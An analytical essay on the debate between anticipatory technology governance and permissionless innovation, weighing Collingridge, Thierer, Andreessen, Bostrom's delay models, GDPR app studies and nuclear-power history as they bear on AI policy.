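# Permissionless innovation and techno-optimism: the case against anticipatory AI governance

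## Early deliberation about technology and why some oppose it

Permissionless innovation is the policy of letting anyone try a new technology by default and dealing with problems as they appear. The policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote its best-known defence, a 2014 book of the same name. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which describes technology and markets as the main source of human welfare and calls for accelerating both. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, want much the same, especially for AI. These ideas now appear throughout the American dispute over AI law.

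Opponents of anticipatory governance argue against an older idea from the study of science policy, usually called upstream deliberation. The idea is that a society should discuss what a technology is for, and what might go wrong with it, before researchers settle on directions and designs. It is hard to say whether the opponents' arguments count against such discussion itself or only against making innovators wait for permission, partly because advocates of early discussion have not always separated the two either.

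### The dilemma of control

The case for starting early relies on David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, and that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. By the time everyone can see the effects, "control has become costly and slow", a line from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

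Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a manufacturer or a government could have altered the car's design and use with little effort, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air or the lead in the petrol. Today the harms are well known, but so many other things have grown up around the car that it is very hard to change, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

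Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A big AI data centre fits that list fairly well, but the written instructions that shape a chatbot's manner don't, because its maker can revise them in an afternoon. Many readers have instead drawn the more obvious lesson that discussion should start before a technology becomes entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma constantly and mostly skip his advice about correctable decisions.

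So Collingridge's work does not fully support either side. Thierer also quotes the dilemma, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), and Collingridge's distrust of foresight and preference for trial and error resemble Thierer's. But the trial and error Collingridge wanted required rival interest groups to share power, each with a veto, which is further from permissionless innovation than most proposals for citizens' panels are.

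Croy also points out a flaw in Collingridge's remedy. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution any better than they could have predicted the pollution. If ignorance were total, there would be no reason to prefer the flexible path to any other. Croy responds that ignorance is usually not total, because most technologies allow some prediction, and more becomes possible with experience.

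The record of regulation mostly supports Croy. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety risks and finds the dilemma real, but much less disabling than its strongest form implies. New machines often do harm in familiar ways. A new type of engine, for example, still emits known gases, so regulators can estimate much of the risk without waiting for decades of use. The possible failures of nuclear power and civil aviation were much harder to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent operators controlled the technology and could build in several layers of protection.

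The hard cases in that article are risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and technologies that are broad, loosely defined sets of capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fit both descriptions. If so, the dilemma applies to AI at nearly full strength, making early forecasts worse and late repairs harder. It therefore settles less of the debate than either side would like.

### Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation

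The most developed answer to the dilemma came from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. A 2003 American law required the federal nanotechnology programme to seek regular public input and to build societal concerns into the research. Under that law, the National Science Foundation gave Arizona State University $6.2 million to run a Center for Nanotechnology in Society from 2005 to 2010. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes the centre's work. Guston's later *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) repeats the definition of anticipatory governance as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". This capacity has three parts.

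Foresight means writing several plausible futures for people to debate. The centre's staff wrote short scenes based on the scientific literature, had nanotechnology researchers remove technical errors, and gave the scenes to classrooms and other groups. They also ran scenario workshops with laboratories. One laboratory was building a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and its researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards.

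Engagement means two-way exchange between researchers and the public. Its largest trial was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of spring 2008, in which lay people at six sites across the United States deliberated about using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Integration places social scientists in laboratories. One project trained ten doctoral students and coordinated twenty laboratory studies on three continents. Guston reports that the laboratory scientists became more reflective and changed some of their practices.

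This evidence comes from the people who ran the programme, and it is about whether laboratories changed, not whether the technology turned out better. It does show how mild the programme was, since nobody at the centre could stop an experiment. Guston lists the lack of an institution ready to connect a citizens' forum to policy as an unsolved problem.

One objection to early deliberation is that it requires knowledge of the future that nobody has. The chemist Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that science advances by unpredictable steps and its practical uses are even less predictable, so outsiders can damage science but cannot steer it. His evidence was a BBC radio programme in January 1945, seven months before the bombing of Hiroshima, on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity.

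Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger*, contrasts this with the case of Frederick Soddy, another chemist. By the time of the First World War, Soddy was warning that atomic energy could be used for destruction, though he had no idea what mechanism would release it. H. G. Wells dedicated a novel about atomic war to Soddy's popular book on radium. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, and when he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction a year later, he wanted to keep it secret because Wells had shown him what it would mean. Guston sees this as anticipation without prediction, in which people can prepare for an outcome they cannot forecast.

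Soddy's warning refutes the claim that nobody could have thought of the bomb. It is weaker support for public deliberation, because he persuaded hardly anyone, and even if the public had listened in 1915, it would have had no good way to tell his warning from the many that came to nothing.

In Britain, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten turned similar ideas into a four-part checklist for research funders in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). Anticipation is systematic thinking about what might happen. Reflexivity means that institutions examine their own assumptions and commitments. Inclusion brings in people beyond the usual experts. Responsiveness is the capacity to change course in response to what the other three reveal, and without it they have no practical effect.

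### What happened to SPICE

The three worked alongside a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which studied whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The team planned a small outdoor test in which a tethered balloon would lift a hose to about one kilometre to spray water. The public research councils that funded the project required a review before the test could go ahead. According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an independent panel judged the team's answers to a set of criteria based on the four dimensions, then advised the councils whether to allow the test and on what conditions.

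In 2011 the panel wanted more work on possible uses and on public views, and the councils postponed the test. In 2012 the project's leader called it off, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that raised questions about conflicts of interest. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

An ordinary safety review would probably have approved the experiment, since spraying a little water from a balloon endangers almost nobody. The panel asked about matters that such a review leaves out, such as who would use the technology and who would own it. Advocates of early deliberation can fairly count that broader questioning as a success, though opponents can also fairly point out that a harmless experiment never took place.

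### Discussing, steering and permitting

The SPICE panel advised funders on how to use their own money, so a private inventor with a balloon and a hose would not have needed its approval. SPICE is therefore a case of steering research funds, which is distinct from two related activities.

Discussing purposes, as the citizens did in 2008, leaves everyone free to ignore the result. Steering means that a public body chooses what to pay for and on what terms, a choice it has to make anyway. The Research Excellence Framework's *Responsible Innovation* records that the European Commission did this in 2011, when it announced that it would organise its research area around responsible innovation. Requiring permission means that a law forbids the release of a product until an official agrees, as with new medicines. Unlike steering, it binds people who never asked for public money. Lawyers call such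 rules ex ante because they apply before release. Ex post remedies, such as a lawsuit for damages, apply after harm has occurred.

The distinction between steering and requiring permission is not absolute. A scientist with only one possible funder will experience steering as a permission requirement. Guston's list of options between simply going ahead and banning includes licences as well as liability, standards and codes of conduct, so anticipatory governance does not rule out requiring permission.

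A recent AI case shows how easily a call for early public deliberation can merge with a demand that developers get permission first. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories wanted the public to weigh the purpose of a technology that did not yet exist, which is about as early as deliberation can happen. They were also demanding a very strict form of permission. Someone could want the public discussion and reject the ban, but the statement combines them.

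### The precautionary principle

Much of the hostility to early deliberation is aimed at the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. The principle is usually traced to West Germany in the 1970s, where policymakers worried about air pollution and dying forests adopted a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, though Andreessen gives a different account of why it was invented. The German version was fairly moderate. According to the packaging-law article *Precautionary Principle*, officials were to act before they had strong proof of harm, and also to weigh the likely costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing. IATP's *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* adds that the concept also covered cost-effectiveness and the fallibility of human understanding.

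The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which more than 175 countries signed in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle does not require innovators to prove anything.

The strong form of the precautionary principle combines public deliberation with a requirement for permission. In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. Their statement also called for an open and democratic process that included the people who might be affected. Opponents therefore have some basis for attacking deliberation and permission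 together.

Critics say that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written that it could paralyse decisions, since doing nothing also carries risks. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives the example of a regulator with modern climate science who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might well refuse, which would prevent both global warming and the escape from mass poverty. The OECD answers that the regulator could instead allow the engine and review its effects at intervals, or begin with small trials.

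Waiting for proof also has a bad record. The same chapter cites the European Environment Agency's finding that in most of the historical cases it reviewed, the harm had become more widespread by the time there was strong evidence of its cause.

Opponents of early deliberation make three main arguments. The first is that people learn more from experience than from foresight, since they discover what a technology does, and how to live with it, mostly by using it. The second is that people die when a cure or safety device is delayed, and those deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a reckless product. The third is that planners know too little to choose a good direction, because the knowledge they would need is scattered among millions of people and no panel or ministry can collect it.

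## Adam Thierer's "Permissionless Innovation": experiment by default

Thierer (2016) makes the fullest case for learning by experience in *Permissionless Innovation*, the expanded edition of a book he wrote at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. He starts with what he calls the permission question, which is whether inventors must get public officials' approval before they develop and release something new.

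Thierer describes two approaches to new technology. He defines the precautionary principle as the belief that innovations should be "curtailed or disallowed" until their developers can prove that they will cause no harm to people, groups, cultural norms, or existing laws and traditions. Under permissionless innovation, experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society.

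Thierer's version of precaution requires proof that an innovation will cause no harm, even to customs, which is stricter than the Wingspread statement and far stricter than the Rio Declaration. A government could follow both the Rio Declaration and Thierer's default if it accepted a serious but uncertain threat as a compelling case. In a table of opposed attitudes, he also lists "anticipation and regulation" as a single entry on the precautionary side, as if they were one activity.

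### Why the burden of proof falls on the regulator

The argument begins with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose book *Searching for Safety* (1988) attacked what he called "trial without error". A rule that forbids people to try anything until they know it is safe requires knowledge that they can often get only by trying. Applied strictly, it would forbid everything. Wildavsky also pointed out that if trying new things becomes harder, people try fewer of them, and existing dangers remain. Thierer applies this to driverless cars. When he wrote, more than 30,000 Americans were dying in road collisions each year, and driver error was thought to be the main reason for over 90 percent of crashes, so delaying driverless cars also carried risks.

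He then argues that people adapt to new technologies. In the late nineteenth century the *New York Times* complained about "Kodak fiends" who photographed strangers, and in 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote an article calling for legal limits on the practice. In 1966 *Life* magazine warned of cheap bugging devices sold over the counter. Privacy groups objected to Gmail in 2004 because Google's software scanned messages to choose advertisements, and by 2012 the service had 425 million users. Thierer finds that in each case people resisted the technology, gradually adjusted, and came to treat it as normal.

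These examples are real, but nearly all of them are communications devices that people feared would erode privacy or good manners. Adaptation doesn't protect people from every kind of harm. People got used to leaded petrol, for example, but remained just as vulnerable to the lead. The alarm that Thierer plays down also sometimes helps people adapt. Warren and Brandeis's article expressed such alarm, and American courts built much of their privacy law on it. Thierer later recommends privacy lawsuits as an alternative to new regulation.

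Thierer next argues that rules can prevent benefits that nobody ever sees. In 2013 Edith Ramirez, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, said that companies should not collect personal data without an identified purpose. Thierer replies that translation tools, spam filters and instant spell-checkers came from people finding new uses for existing data. He thinks Ramirez's rule would have forced their inventors to ask officials in Washington for permission. This is the reasoning behind his slogan that planning for every worst case means the best case never comes about.

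Waiting for a regulator's decision can hurt a company even when the decision is favourable. Free World Dialup, an American start-up offering free voice calls over the internet, asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply to it. The commission agreed after 18 months. Meanwhile, the foreign founders of Skype had gone ahead without asking, and their head start helped to put the American company out of business.

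Thierer therefore concludes that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to prove the need. Uncertainty about the future is not enough to support this conclusion, because people who cannot foresee harms cannot foresee benefits either. Thierer also relies on two assertions, that the benefits of innovation usually outweigh the harms and that mistakes can usually be repaired. Collingridge doubted that mistakes could be repaired so easily, so Thierer's default is most convincing for products that their makers can easily change or withdraw.

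### A test for exceptions

Thierer's original *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) had no section on when precaution is justified, and he writes that this was the main question people then asked him. In 2016 he answered with a table of five criteria. Precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally doesn't when the harm is highly improbable, intangible, distant, reversible or trivial.

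Many hard cases meet some of Thierer's criteria but not others, and he gives no rule for deciding them. The harm from leaded petrol, for example, was tangible and, for many children, irreversible, but it built up slowly. He also doesn't say how much evidence it takes to call a harm probable when a technology is too new to have a track record.

The requirement that a harm be highly probable is the most problematic. Suppose an experiment has a one in a thousand chance of starting an epidemic that would kill ten million people. The harm would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, and might be immediate, but it is highly improbable, which counts against precaution under the table. Yet the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. The benefit-cost analysis that Thierer wants for every new regulation would include those expected deaths, so his two methods can give opposite answers.

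Thierer's own examples, government restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas, fit the criteria badly. Any particular buyer of uranium is unlikely to cause a disaster, and a bazooka, though deadly, cannot cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear explosion. Since Thierer accepts both restrictions, it is probably fairer to read the criteria as considerations that strengthen the case for restriction than as conditions that must all hold. This reading makes the test more sensible but leaves the disputed cases to judgement.

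### What Thierer accepts

Thierer says that his position is not absolutist, and the last part of the book supports this. He wants regulators to state the problem, compare several remedies, including doing nothing, and estimate the benefits and costs of each. He also wants rules about technology to expire after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renew them. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable, applied to laws instead of machines. For most harms, he would rely on remedies that apply after the harm occurs: product-liability suits, contract enforcement, and FTC action against unfair or deceptive practices.

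He also does not object to precaution that people choose for themselves. A family, company or profession may sensibly take steps that would be foolish to require of everyone by law. He praises "privacy by design", which means building protection into a product from the start, and says that companies should consider it "before new services are rolled out". He supports similar efforts for safety and security, so long as governments do not make them compulsory. A company that follows this advice has to anticipate problems while it can still change the design.

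Thierer treats human genetics as a special case. Cloning, genetic experiments on people and the selection of children's traits raise questions about what it means to be human, and he thinks such questions may demand "an even more exhaustive exploration" of a technology's effects. He also includes bodily enhancement, which was the subject of the National Citizens' Technology Forum in 2008. The forum, the largest public exercise in anticipatory governance, therefore dealt with a topic on which that approach's best-known opponent favours more deliberation.

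Thierer himself took part in early public discussion of new technologies to argue against early rules. The appendix lists comments he submitted in 2013 to the FTC on the privacy and security of internet-connected household devices, and to the aviation regulator on commercial drones. Both technologies had, in his words, "barely made it out of the cradle".

One part of the book does count against deliberation itself. Thierer says that neither accusations of harm nor calls for policy should rest on hypothetical worst cases, and he attributes much early worry to nostalgia, elitism and a natural bias towards pessimism. A citizens' panel that meets before a technology exists has only hypothetical cases to discuss, so if those are worthless, the panel is too. But his evidence is mostly about false alarms, which do much less damage in a discussion than in a statute.

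### America and Europe

Thierer's main evidence is the history of the internet. American policymakers took a permissive approach to it in the 1990s. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 kept the old telephone and broadcasting rules from applying to the internet, and one provision, Section 230, protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework under which the private sector would lead. The European Union, by contrast, adopted a Data Protection Directive in 1995 that restricted how companies could collect and use personal data. Thierer sees precautionary thinking throughout European policy.

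He then compares the results:

| Measure | Figures Thierer gives |
| --- | --- |
| Ten most innovative companies, in a Booz & Company survey | Nine American, none European |
| Fifteen most valuable internet companies | Eleven American, none European; combined value of all fifteen nearly $2.5 trillion |
| Apple, Google and Facebook, 2015 | Each worth more than all of Europe's billion-dollar technology start-ups together |
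| Airbnb, 2015 | Worth more than all of Germany's billion-dollar technology companies together |

The gap is enormous, but these figures provide little evidence of its cause. Six of the nine American firms on the innovation list, among them IBM, General Electric and Procter & Gamble, were founded before 1980. Internet policy in the 1990s may have helped Apple and Microsoft grow, but it cannot explain why they were founded in America. The values also measure what companies are worth to shareholders, while many of the benefits went to users, including Europeans.

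Thierer himself cites a deep European fear of failure as another cause. If that fear produces both cautious laws and cautious entrepreneurs, the laws may add little to the damage.

Politicians still make this comparison. Early in 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Europeans that they were "late to the race" in AI because of their digital rules. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) contrasts his criticism with the work of Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) argues that Europe lags mainly because the EU has failed to reproduce certain features of the American system, rather than because of strict regulation. European start-ups have shallower capital markets, and bankruptcy law in much of Europe treats failed founders more harshly. A company that succeeds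 in one member state also has to deal with other languages and national laws before it can sell to the whole continent.

Bradford and Thierer agree that Europe makes failure too expensive. They disagree about how much of Europe's lag to blame on technology rules. Bradford's argument is stronger, because the causes she identifies could produce a large gap even if Europe and the United States had identical privacy laws. The rules could still destroy some useful products, even if they aren't the reason Europe has no Google.

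A different objection is that the internet began as state-directed research. The American government paid for ARPAnet, the network that grew into the internet, and decided what it was for, which was large-scale steering in the sense used earlier.

Thierer doesn't answer this objection directly, but it can be answered from his history of ARPAnet, on the grounds that the state may have built the network but had no idea what it was good for. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that using the network for commercial profit was illegal. While the ban lasted, he says, the network was mostly a closed club for academics, engineers and officials, and online business took off only after the government opened it to commerce in the early 1990s.

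This reply is partly right, since the people who imposed the ban did fail to imagine online shopping or search engines. But the network would not have existed without public money, and useful inventions did appear while the ban was in force. Thierer lists email among the innovations of the commercial period, although the handbook he quotes already has a rule about electronic mail.

The opening was also a deliberate public choice. When online commerce had barely begun, the Clinton administration set out in its framework what sort of place the internet should be, and decided that businesses should not need permission. This looks much like early deliberation with a permissive result. Section 230 also ruled out many of the lawsuits that could have taken the place of permission. The early internet is therefore a poor test of the ex post remedies that Thierer recommends for other technologies.

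### The lost apps

Research on phone apps comes closer to isolating the effect of one law than a comparison of two continents does. In May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive. It gave users more control over their data and allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and afterwards the number of new ones fell by 47.2 percent.

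The disappearances mattered little to users, since the departed apps had only about 3 percent of total usage. The loss of new apps matters more. The number that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7 percent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so they gave up future successes almost as often as future failures, which is the kind of unseen loss Thierer has in mind.

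Janßen and colleagues put a size on the loss with a model of how people choose apps. One number in it, running from 0 to 1, expresses how easily one app can replace another, and they estimate it at about 0.36. Removing 47.2 percent of apps at random leaves a share of 0.528. In the model, the value of the remaining choice shrinks roughly in line with that share raised to the power of 1 − 0.36:

0.528^0.64 ≈ 0.66

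In the full calculation, users lose 32 percent of consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

The study lacks a comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. Within a year of the law, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers had disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. Janßen and colleagues infer that the law had worldwide effects, but the same pattern would appear if something else had removed the apps.

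Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, point to Google's removal of outdated apps as a possible cause of the mass exit. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it began the first large clear-out of outdated apps in its store's ten years. On a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop. Apps that asked for sensitive data left Google's store at nearly twice the rate of others, 29.7 against 15.6 percent in one quarter, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. The clear-out probably explains much of the mass exit.

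It explains the fall in new apps less easily, because new entries also halved in Apple's store. The decline began before May 2018 on both platforms, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the boom in apps was ending. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. That is direct evidence of some loss, but far less than half of all new apps, even allowing for developers who had already quit and so were not surveyed.

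The benefits are just as uncertain. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 to 44 percent, partly continuing an earlier trend. But Kollnig and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, found about as many tracking companies in the average app in 2020 as in 2017. They also cite earlier work in which fewer than 10 percent of apps asked for the consent the law requires. Defenders of the law still have to explain what users gained, and critics have to explain how a rule that most developers ignored could have done so much harm. Fear of fines may be part of the answer, since it could have driven out careful developers while careless ones stayed in the market.

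Whatever the true number of lost apps, the GDPR did not require developers to get official approval before releasing an app. The law sets binding conditions on the use of data and punishes breaches, so the study is evidence about the harm from ex ante rules. It gives some indirect support to Thierer's case against licensing, but it doesn't bear on whether people should discuss a technology before it exists.

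## Andreessen and the effective accelerationists on delay and planning

Thierer makes exceptions to his default and approves of companies that think about harm early, but Andreessen (2023) makes hardly any exceptions in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The manifesto is a long series of short declarations, most beginning "We believe", and contains more assertion than argument. It does contain two arguments, one about the harm done by delay and one about the limits of planning.

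### The cost of delay

Andreessen expects AI to reduce deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He infers that slowing AI down in any way would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

He then lists the enemies of progress, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. The precautionary principle is one of them, along with "risk management", "existential risk" and "tech ethics". Tech ethics consists mostly of people discussing what technology should be for and what it might do to others, and ethicists can rarely stop anybody from building anything. Andreessen is therefore attacking early deliberation itself as well as regulation. (The manifesto also praises free discourse, so he presumably doesn't want to silence anyone. He does promise to explain to his opponents that their fears are unwarranted.)

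Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. Both questions bear on a calculation that the manifesto leaves out. Suppose that a delay of d years cuts the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, that the catastrophe would kill N people, and that the technology would save L lives a year. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

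Δp × N > L × d

If a technology would save one million lives a year, delaying it by a year would lose one million lives. To break even against a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, the delay would have to lower the risk of that catastrophe by one million divided by eight billion, which is 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. A year of safety work that lowered the risk from 5 percent to 4.98 percent would be worth the delay.

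Andreessen is right that delay can kill, but whether to delay depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the extra time would help. People who study existential risk and risk management are trying to estimate both. The calculation also gives no reason to object to discussion that delays nothing. Nanotechnology research continued while the citizens' forum of 2008 met, so the forum caused no delay.

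Accelerationists can reply that delay might increase the risk, which would make Δp negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would make a sudden, dangerous advance when it ended. These are serious worries about a badly run pause. They are also predictions about a technology's future, and people have to make and compare such predictions to tell whether speed is safer.

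### How long to wait

The most careful version of the argument that delay kills comes, surprisingly, from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it.

In his simplest model the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without it. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when

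(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting, which gives safety researchers more time while people go on dying of other causes. In the basic version, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk that launching today would kill everyone, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If it falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, which leaves a risk of almost 19 percent. If it halves each year, the best delay is about two and a half years, which leaves a risk of 3.4 percent.

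Bostrom finds that the best delays are mostly modest, unless the starting risk is very high and safety work is fairly slow. He also thinks researchers would learn fastest once they had the finished system to study. He therefore advises moving quickly until such a system exists, then being ready to pause for months or perhaps a few years before releasing it widely.

The short delays depend partly on a simplification. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. That would be 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million. Real death rates start low and climb as people age, so a short wait costs far fewer lives than the model implies. With today's death rate in the formula, the eight months become about eleven years, and the two and a half years become a little over four.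 (The eleven years would shrink somewhat, because the people now alive would be getting older throughout.)

The models also include only people alive now, a limit Bostrom acknowledges. He showed in 2003 that when future generations are included, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism, which Häggström calls abhorrent. The term describes the first half of Bostrom's advice better than the second. Andreessen's manifesto, by contrast, allows no pause at any stage.

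### Nuclear power

Andreessen's main example of a deadly delay is nuclear power. He says the precautionary principle was invented to stop it, which doesn't fit the principle's origin in West German pollution policy. He calls the failure to build more reactors perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

Andreessen has good evidence that nuclear power saves lives. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen used European estimates of deaths from each source of electricity, mainly through air pollution. Coal kills about 28.7 people per terawatt-hour, natural gas 2.8 and nuclear power 0.07. Assuming that coal would have supplied about 95 percent of the missing electricity without reactors, and gas the rest, they estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between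 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. The death rates for coal and gas could be four times too high or too low, but nuclear power would still cause far fewer deaths than either.

Andreessen is complaining about reactors that utilities didn't build, which these figures leave out. By the end of 1982 American utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the federal energy statistics agency, collected the reasons, and many cancellations had more than one.

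| Reason | Reactors cancelled wholly or partly for it |
| --- | --- |
| Lower forecasts of demand | About 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused certification | 6 |

The utilities never gave changing regulation as the only reason. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), from the auditing office of Congress, reports a similar mixture of weak demand, scarce finance and slow, uncoordinated regulation. These causes are hard to separate because, as EIA points out, regulation lengthened construction and raised its cost, which made reactors harder to finance and coal more competitive.

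Researchers disagree about how much regulation contributed to the cost of American nuclear plants. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* describes research on 50 years of construction, in which changes in safety regulation explained some of the excess cost. Surprisingly, later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Roger Pielke Jr. blames policy choices, since several other countries avoided the same rise in costs.

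The cancellations probably led to more deaths. The 100 reactors had a combined capacity of about 110 gigawatts. If they had run at 65 percent of capacity in place of coal, they would have prevented roughly 18,000 deaths a year at Kharecha and Hansen's rates. If they had replaced gas instead, they would have prevented fewer than 2,000 a year.

Construction of nuclear plants slowed much further after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) find that the slowdown came mostly in democracies, and they trace part of it to lobbying. Fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American politicians after the accident, and their donations were associated with votes against nuclear power only from then on. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. Makarin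 and colleagues estimate that the world lost 318 million years of life because of the slowdown, though they warn against taking the number literally.

This supports Andreessen's claim that the retreat from nuclear power killed people. It gives less support to his explanation, because the lobbyists were exploiting fear of a real accident to protect a competing industry.

The nuclear story is also a poor argument against early deliberation. Some of the most expensive rules came late, when regulators imposed new requirements on half-built plants. EIA says that operating reactors had revealed many safety problems nobody had foreseen. Changing a reactor costs much less before it is built, so this history gives some support to discussing safety before the design is settled.

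### Whether each technology is good

The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied to the manifesto in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He agrees that technology has been the main source of human improvement, and that activists and regulators badly damaged nuclear power. But he thinks Andreessen is wrong to infer that every new technology is good. Fentanyl makers have become far more productive in recent years, which almost nobody welcomes, and the invention of cigarettes wasn't good for humanity either. Even for nuclear power, the fact that a country has far too much regulation doesn't mean it should have none.

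One of Yglesias's readers answered that techno-optimists accept that not all progress is good, but think activists and officials are the wrong people to decide which progress to allow. This is a better argument than the one Yglesias attacks, and the history of nuclear power lends it some support, since politicians with fossil-fuel donors were unlikely to judge reactors impartially. But if officials don't decide, developers and their customers will, and like willing buyers and sellers of fentanyl, they have little reason to care about harm to anyone else.

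The reader's answer is about who may forbid a technology, not who may discuss it. If officials are poor judges, more people have reason to examine their reasoning. Noah Smith, an economist who endorses the manifesto, comes close to this view in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He thinks inventors give society new options and society has to work out how to use them. Factory work, for example, became tolerable only after many years of labour regulation.

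### Why planning is supposed to fail

Andreessen takes his case against planning from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices convey scattered knowledge which a planner at the centre never sees. (The manifesto also regrets that America did not build the 1,000 nuclear plants President Nixon called for in 1973, which would have been central planning on a heroic scale.)

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a similar case in terms of physics and engineering. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded an AI chip company, posted the notes in 2022 as Beff Jezos, the first name on Andreessen's list of "patron saints". The notes describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds resources and uses them to make civilisation grow.

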